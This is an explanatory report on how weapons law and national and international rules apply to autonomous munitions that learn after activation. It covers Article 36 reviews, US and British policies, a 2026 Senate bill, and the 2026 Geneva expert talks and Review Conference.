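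Autonomous weapons also give reviewers more to assess. Normally the people who choose a target have to distinguish it from civilians and take precautions, so a weapons review can leave those rules out. If the weapon selects the target, reviewers have to judge whether the state could still comply with those rules. There is no agreed standard. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was military, while at least two states require "reasonable certainty", and neither phrase translates easily into an error rate for a machine. Some legal writers propose that a weapon should do at least as well as a trained human operator. A weapon that learns has to keep meeting the state's chosen standard after the review.

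### When a changed weapon counts as new

States that conduct legal reviews of weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification may be legally significant. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view of modifications that alter a weapon's function. Both were presumably thinking of changes made by human engineers, but the same reasoning applies when a weapon changes itself. A munition that rewrote its own recognition model during flight could therefore legally become a new weapon.

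The amount of software that changes is a poor guide to whether a weapon needs another review, because one altered number in the recogniser can matter more than a new navigation filter. Small changes can also add up. If each update raises the rate of false targets by 10%, no single update looks important, but ten of them make the rate about 2.6 times the original. Reviewers therefore need to compare each version with the last one they reviewed, not the one just before it. This applies to updates between missions as much as to learning in flight.

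A weapon may need a new review even when its software has not changed. If reviewers approved a frozen recogniser for use in forests and the army then sends it to a desert, their description of normal use no longer matches how the weapon is used.

### Repeated reviews in the field

Before a weapon is used, reviewers probably cannot assess everything it might learn, except in the most tightly constrained systems. They would have to anticipate every situation that could trigger learning, work out the resulting change and decide whether the new behaviour was lawful.

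The most widely supported proposal is therefore to review the weapon before deployment and repeatedly while it is in service. In the version legal scholars Vestner and Rossi described in 2021, a state would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios. Developers would then monitor its performance continuously and report to regulators, who could reassess the weapon.

Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, so a review held after a weapon's behaviour has changed may come too late. For example, a weapon might learn on Tuesday to treat buses as targets but not be inspected until Friday. Repeated reviews satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review. Reviewers can leave less to later reviews when what the weapon could learn poses a greater legal risk.

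Suppose an armed drone returns to base after each flight, and its recogniser accepts 0.02 false targets per km². The reviewers would tolerate up to 0.05. If engineers can show that learning raises the rate by at most 0.002 per flight hour, the next review is due within 15 flight hours. If a single misleading scene could push the rate past 0.05, no interval would be short enough. The proposal therefore depends on a limit to how fast the weapon can learn something harmful, which is difficult to establish for a recognition model.

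Repeated reviews do not help with an expendable munition, because it learns, attacks and destroys itself in the same flight. Reviewers would have to assess the whole flight in advance.

The obstacles to reviewing reusable weapons again are mostly practical. The reviewers need access to the weapons during combat and technical experts who can examine them. Each weapon may also have learned something different. If each of 200 drones flew once a day and needed a ten-day review after every ten flights, half would be grounded at any time. Boulanin and Verbruggen described the possibility of a weapon reporting what it has learned so that its users can tell whether it may need a new legal review. But a weapon can report that its parameters have changed much more easily than it can report whether the change matters legally.

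The army could instead combine the recordings from all 200 drones, train one new model on them and review it before loading it onto the drones. The army would then need one review instead of 200, and no drone would have to learn in flight.

### Three changes compared

Some learned changes may need no further review. One proposal distinguishes optimisation from new behaviour. A weapon optimises if it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal without increasing the risk of unlawful attacks, for example by learning to aim ahead of a moving vehicle. Learning to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed would go beyond optimisation, even if the weapon then destroyed more targets. Boothby, who writes on weapons law, similarly accepts learning that helps a weapon detect civilians more reliably, but rejects learning that loosens preset limits based on targeting law.

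#### A corrected fin gain

In the earlier example, a missile with weak fins raised its gain from 1 to 1.43 and then rolled almost exactly as designed. Its approved targets and search area stayed the same, and the correction kept it close to the accuracy the reviewers had assumed. The missile would need no new review as long as the gain stayed within limits engineers had tested.

A gain can still matter legally if it affects where the weapon lands. If a faulty update made a bomb miss by 40 metres, the bomb might hit a house that the attacker had reasonably considered safe. The reviewers therefore need to know the worst accuracy that the permitted gains could produce.

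#### A lowered recognition threshold

Suppose a munition attacks an object only if its model classifies it as a tank with at least 90% confidence. During a long search, it learns to lower this threshold to 70% because doing so finds more tanks. If the change raises the density of false targets from 0.02 to 0.05 per km², the chance of encountering at least one while searching 10 km² rises from 18% to 39%.

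Lowering the threshold increases the risk to civilians, so legally it is not optimisation, although an engineer might well call it that because the munition's goal is still to destroy tanks. The parties to the protocol must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian, and a lower threshold weakens that verification. The change needs a new review unless the original one already covered a threshold of 70%. Engineers who wanted to lower the threshold between missions could ask for that review first, but this would not be possible if the munition lowered it during flight.

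#### A newly learned target class

Suppose the munition is approved to attack tanks, detects unfamiliar vehicles travelling with them, and learns to treat those as targets too. They may be ammunition carriers or ambulances. The reviewers never considered whether the munition could distinguish this class from civilian or protected vehicles, so it would need a new review before it attacked one. Until then, it could photograph and report them.

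A familiar tank under a new camouflage net is a harder case. If the munition learns to recognise it, the list of approved targets stays the same, but the munition now accepts a wider range of objects as tanks, possibly including farm machinery under similar netting. The legal problem is then much the same as with the lowered threshold, although users would want the munition to recognise the camouflaged tank.

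The distinction between optimisation and new behaviour also depends on being able to measure the change in risk. A munition rarely receives feedback on whether its identifications were correct, and adaptation that improves average accuracy can reduce accuracy in some conditions. Even learning meant to protect civilians, which Boothby would accept, might therefore endanger some of them without anyone noticing.

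### Approving a range of change in advance

Reviewers could also approve a range of permitted changes before deployment. They might let the missile's roll gain vary between 0.7 and 1.5 and the munition's threshold between 85% and 99%, but keep the list of target classes fixed. Engineers would test the weapon across this range and add a monitor to keep it within the range. The weapon would need a new review only if someone wanted to widen the range or use the weapon differently.

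This approach suits Article 36 because the review comes before use, and it works for expendable weapons. In 2018, the Office of the US Secretary of Defense suggested a similar approach for highly adaptive systems, in which software would restrict them to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable behaviors" while they were running.

A threshold is easy to handle this way if the model is frozen. Lowering the threshold can only add to the objects the model accepts, so a test at the lowest permitted setting gives the highest density of false targets. For fin gains, the worst case may lie inside the range, but engineers can search for it in simulation.

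A recognition model that learns from images has no equivalent of a lowest setting, and reviewers could not work out from limits on its parameters which objects it might accept. They could instead define the range by its results, for example by requiring that the model never mistake more than 2% of civilian vehicles for targets. That limit is clear, but the munition can't check in flight whether it is meeting it without knowing which vehicles are civilian. The reviewers would have good grounds to approve the frozen model, but not to let it keep learning in flight.

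They might make an exception for learning that can only make the munition stricter about what it attacks, as long as they also considered that the munition might pass over one object and go on to attack another.

### National rules on changes

States also have their own rules, with varying legal force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and the British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, are internal policies. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, is a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June 2026. It went to the Armed Services Committee and would have legal force only if enacted.

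| Rule | Status | Main trigger for new tests or a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Treaty law, binding on the parties | A new weapon, usually including one with legally significant modifications |
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal US policy | Any later change, for tests; a substantial difference from what officials approved, for senior review |
| JSP 936 | Internal British policy | An update to the AI, or behaviour outside acceptable bounds |
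| S. 4697 | Proposal | Any later change, for tests; a material difference from what officials approved, for senior review |

#### The US directive

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden, large-scale attacks. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it lists laser-guided munitions as an example. A Laser JDAM following a laser spot would therefore probably fall outside it, even if its fin gains changed during flight.

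An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from before and fall outside the scope of the original approval. The directive does not define how large the difference must be. Intended modifications also require a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate legal review requirement.

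The rules on testing are broader. Any change made after initial operational testing must go through appropriate tests to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new "operating states" and, as the department's director of operational testing decides, examine how the weapon behaves in each.

These provisions do not mention machine learning or specify who has to make the change. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which could include the parameters of a learning model. On that reading, a model that updated itself ten times a second would pass through 36,000 states in an hour. Testers could not test each state, so they would have to group them or test the learning process as a whole. The provisions fit updates by engineers much better. Another provision requires tests to confirm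 that the weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which suggests that the Department expected people to make the corrections.

The department has since added procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in a manual that took effect in December 2024 (Department of Defense, 2024). The directive appears to remain in force in late 2026, though its terms are under debate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

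The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress, and it does not bind agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons.

A newer US memo on counter-drone weapons, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026, is intended to reduce repeated reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, and lawyers should finish weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected copy of what appears to be the same memo, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’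 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The rule against repeated safety reviews is reasonable for a fixed weapon, since a second review of the same software would probably find little. Before applying the rule to a weapon that learns, someone would have to check whether it was still the same system.

#### The British policy

JSP 936 recommends ("should") that if a system's requirements include modification in use, for example through online learning, its planners set out how they will control and assure the modification. A later paragraph requires ("must") the users of any AI intended for modification to have procedures to ensure that its behaviour remains acceptable and that they understand any change in risk.

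After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting. If this rule also applies to updates in flight, a munition would have to pass these tests between learning something and using it in an attack, which seems unrealistic for a recognition model. The policy also forbids using AI when uncertainty in assuring it creates too much risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must leave service until the appropriate authority has reviewed it.

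These rules would make learning in flight hard to approve, but they do not prohibit it. The Ministry of Defence describes the policy as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and it lets teams adapt requirements they can't meet as long as they manage the additional risk. Britain remains bound by Article 36 whatever the policy allows. The ministry has promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review is due by about November 2026. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the policy.

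#### The Senate bill

S. 4697 would turn much of the US directive into law, with some stricter conditions. It would require a new senior review if a modified weapon differed "materially" from the approved one. The bill omits the directive's further condition that the difference must take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, so smaller changes would probably trigger a review.

The bill would also bar an activated weapon from expanding or modifying the limits on its actions, targets, area or duration without explicit human authorisation. If an uncrewed weapon lost contact with its operator, it could select and attack only targets, or types of target, that an authorised operator had already selected. The munition that learned to treat unfamiliar vehicles as a new class of target therefore could not attack them.

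The bill is less clear about how it would apply to a change in recognition. The U.S. Senate text requires monitoring for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests or a new legal review, but it has no specific rule on learned parameters. For example, an operator might authorise attacks on troop carriers, and the munition's model might then change in flight so that it mistakes ambulances for them. The munition could attack an ambulance without formally changing any limit a human set, because its list of targets would be the same.

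## What have states agreed about weapons that learn after activation?

States have not agreed on any binding international rule for weapons that learn after activation, but government experts meeting in Geneva have drafted common principles for autonomous weapons, including a clause on weapons that change their own mission parameters. The clause has much the same gap as the Senate bill, because how a weapon recognises targets can change while its list of approved targets stays the same.

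### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

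The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. At the 2021 Review Conference, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) attributes the failure to do so mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The parties agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, but the main military powers might not join.

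The parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Most of the work now takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, where state delegations negotiate draft texts. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. At its last session, France and Portugal reminded the other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

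### From the December draft to the September report

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists measures that states should take to keep lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under human judgement and control. One is to ensure that a weapon "cannot significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes, and this covers changes that come from real-time machine learning.

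The word "cannot" refers to what a weapon is able to do, so a state would not meet the measure if it fielded a weapon that could change its own limits, even if the weapon never did so. But the measure is only a recommendation, whereas the same draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

The draft does not define "mission parameters". A neighbouring measure mentions limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, so the term presumably covers at least these. The draft also does not specify how large a change the word "significantly" allows, or who decides.

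Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that in den Bosch presented changes to the text on 28 January, at an online consultation with observers, including civil society groups and states outside the convention. A new rolling text followed on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). The July draft listed four measures on human control, in paragraph 36(a) to (d), down from five in the December text. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep these four and to restore a missing restriction, which would limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

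On 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He said he had split one sub-paragraph in two and used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The day before, Mexico had said that it shared the concerns of Belgium and others about "substantial", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Mexico was discussing legal reviews at the time, so the change may have mainly concerned the review of modified weapons. If in den Bosch meant "throughout" literally, the mission-parameters clause would also have changed from "significantly" to "materially", the word in the Senate bill, though neither word specifies how large a change has to be.

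A United Nations transcript from 4 September, the last day, suggests that the clause was still in the text shortly before adoption. Türkiye put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. The lettering is also consistent with this. If the July draft kept the December order, the clause was 36(c), and splitting an earlier sub-paragraph would have made it 36(d).

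In den Bosch then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The report is dated 4 September, although the meeting ended early on 5 September. Türkiye's statement indicates the subject of paragraph 36(d) but not its wording, and the adopted clause may differ from the December draft.

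Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes other late changes. The final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But delegations removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in how people judge these changes.

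Two of the deletions matter particularly for weapons that learn. Engineers decide during design whether a weapon can change its own limits, often years before anyone uses it. A rule that covers only use could still forbid such a weapon on the battlefield, but other states would have less basis for objecting while it was in development. The deleted requirement for predictability would have given states the most direct ground for challenging a recognition model that changes in flight, whether or not recognition counts as a mission parameter.

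### What the main parties want

The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would prohibit a learning weapon if its users could not foresee its effects. It could also prohibit a weapon with a frozen model and a very large search area, which the mission-parameters clause would not cover. The disadvantage is that someone would have to judge how predictable a weapon was in a particular place, whereas engineers can often check directly whether software can change a stored limit.

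The United States has argued that humanitarian law does not itself require human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 exchange in which Britain accepted this point but replied that control is essential for complying with the law, since people must be able to make informed judgements about using the weapons and to control their effects. In 2021, the United States proposed a code of conduct instead of new law. It opposed binding rules again in 2026, as did Russia.

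Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument. It said the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

China appears on Human Rights Watch's 2021 list of 40 countries that had called for new law, with the note "on use only". A treaty that covered only use would leave states free to develop weapons that learn after activation, and possibly to stockpile them.

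Support for negotiations grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the convention in favour. By the end of the September session, 70 parties and six states that are not parties were in favour. In den Bosch put the total number of parties at 128, so about 55% supported negotiations. This would be enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

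### Which weapons the clause would cover

The clause applies only to weapons that meet the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. On 4 September, in den Bosch explained that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system meets the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose only a category of target, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack. It does not meet the description if they choose a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation.

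A JDAM would therefore fall outside, however its autopilot adjusted its gains, because a person chooses its target. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft would also fall outside, but a loitering munition that searches an area for any tank would fall inside.

In the discussion on 1 September, Norway gave a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road as an example of a specific group, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, even if the operator had identified each of them.

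Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. It argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 31 August). For example, if a munition took two hours to reach Norway's convoy, the tanks might have left and ambulances might be using the road, but the munition would still count as having a target that a human chose.

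### Four changes in flight

Suppose a munition does meet the description. The December wording would then apply as follows:

| Change in flight | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| The autopilot reads new gains from a table | No |
| An adaptive autopilot changes its gains within fixed bounds | No |
| The munition lowers its recognition threshold from 90% to 70% | Unclear |
| The munition enlarges its search area | Yes, if the change is significant and no human intervened |

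#### Gains

Scheduled gains are an easy case. The munition learns nothing, and its targets, area, duration and number of engagements stay the same.

The clause does not appear to restrict adaptive autopilots, even though some engineers call adaptive control online learning. It mentions real-time machine learning only as one way of changing mission parameters, and does not restrict it for other purposes. An update rule that corrects for weak fins does not change those parameters. Türkiye's reading supports this interpretation, since it expressly allows autonomous navigation.

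Türkiye's mention of self-protection in the same statement is harder to interpret. A munition that swerves to avoid an interceptor changes only its path. If it attacked the radar guiding the interceptor, and radars were not on its target list, it would have added a type of target. Türkiye presumably meant the first kind of case, because it referred to functions within parameters a human had already authorised.

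#### A recognition threshold

When a munition lowers its threshold, the approved target is still a tank, and the area, duration and number of engagements stay the same. On a narrow reading of the clause, no mission parameter has changed. That reading would even allow the munition to retrain its whole recognition model in flight.

Two reasons support a broader reading of the clause. Learning in a munition would probably affect recognition more than any other function, so under the narrow reading the reference to machine learning would have little effect. The narrow reading would also allow a munition to mistake lorries for tanks more and more often, as long as its list of targets stayed correct. But if the delegations had meant to include recognition, they could have named it, as they did in another part of the same draft.

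That other provision recommends a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It does not specify whether a person has to make the modification. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold multiplied the density of false targets by two and a half, from 0.02 to 0.05 per km². It would be hard to call that impact insignificant, so the change would need a review before launch.

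Together, the two provisions would discourage most learning of this kind, but the mission-parameters clause might not do so on its own. The drafters could settle this by explicitly mentioning target recognition in that clause.

#### A search area

Enlarging the search area is the clearest case, though the word "significantly" is still ambiguous. If a munition with a circular search area of 10 km² extends the radius by 10%, the area grows by 21%, to 12.1 km². With 0.02 false targets per km², the chance of meeting at least one rises from 18% to 21%, which the user might call insignificant. If the munition does this five times, the area reaches about 26 km² and the chance about 40%. The enlarged area would therefore have to be compared with the area a human last authorised, as with repeated software updates.

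The operator could also authorise the full 26 km² before launch and have the munition search the inner 10 km² first. Under Türkiye's understanding, the later expansion would be acceptable because it stays within limits that a human set. This seems reasonable if the operator has assessed the whole area, but it also lets an operator avoid the clause by setting very wide limits at the start.

Singapore pointed out on 1 September that mission parameters can keep a weapon within certain circumstances, but that the operator cannot control the weather or the enemy's actions. The clause preserves the limits a human set but does not improve them. Improving them depends on the separate recommendation to restrict targets, duration, area and engagements so that users can anticipate the effects.

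### How could anyone check?

Under the December draft, each state would test and review its own weapons and investigate incidents itself. States could voluntarily exchange information about their review practices, but the draft does not provide for inspections by other states. Türkiye said on 4 September that nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

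A state can check its own weapons fairly well. For example, engineers could store the mission parameters, including the search area, in memory that the guidance and recognition software can read but not change. The munition would accept a new search area only in a message with an operator's digital signature. Before launch, the engineers could test whether any part of the software can get around this protection. The protection stays fixed, so the test results still hold during the flight.

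The recognition model needs a different check. The munition could calculate a checksum of the model just before it attacks and transmit the result for engineers to compare with the checksum of the approved version. At one megabit a second, a 256-bit checksum takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send, while the five-million-parameter model in the earlier example would take 160 seconds. Showing that a model has not changed is therefore much easier than recording how it has changed.

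The checksum must cover everything that affects the choice of targets. If the recognition threshold were in a separate settings file, the munition could lower it without altering the model's checksum. The text a language model accumulates as it runs could also change its decisions without changing its parameters. An adaptive autopilot's gains are supposed to change, so engineers would check the update rule and its bounds instead.

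Other states would find all this much harder to verify. A government could publish the checksum of its approved software without revealing the software. Anyone who later recovered an unexploded munition and managed to read its memory could check the contents against that checksum. A match would show that the munition carried the declared version, but that version might include a procedure for learning in flight. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the code, which is the kind of access Türkiye does not want to give. The government could also load different software onto the rest of its stock the day after an inspection.

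Investigators would learn little from watching an attack, because a munition with fixed software can also change its plan in ways that look like learning. They can establish where it struck, but to establish where it was allowed to strike they would need the original mission order, with reliable proof that nobody wrote or altered it after the attack. Even an enlarged search area, the change the clause covers most clearly, would be hard to prove without records from the state that launched the weapon.

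### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which, according to the Red Cross, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

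Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the conference start negotiating a legally binding agreement (NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026)). Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

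Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference agreed on 21 November to give the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

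The decision places no new restrictions on weapons that learn. Before the mandate ends in 2028, the experts could define "mission parameters", decide whether the term includes target recognition, and replace "significantly" with something engineers can measure. The convention's consensus rule would still let a few states block any of these changes or keep the instrument from becoming binding.
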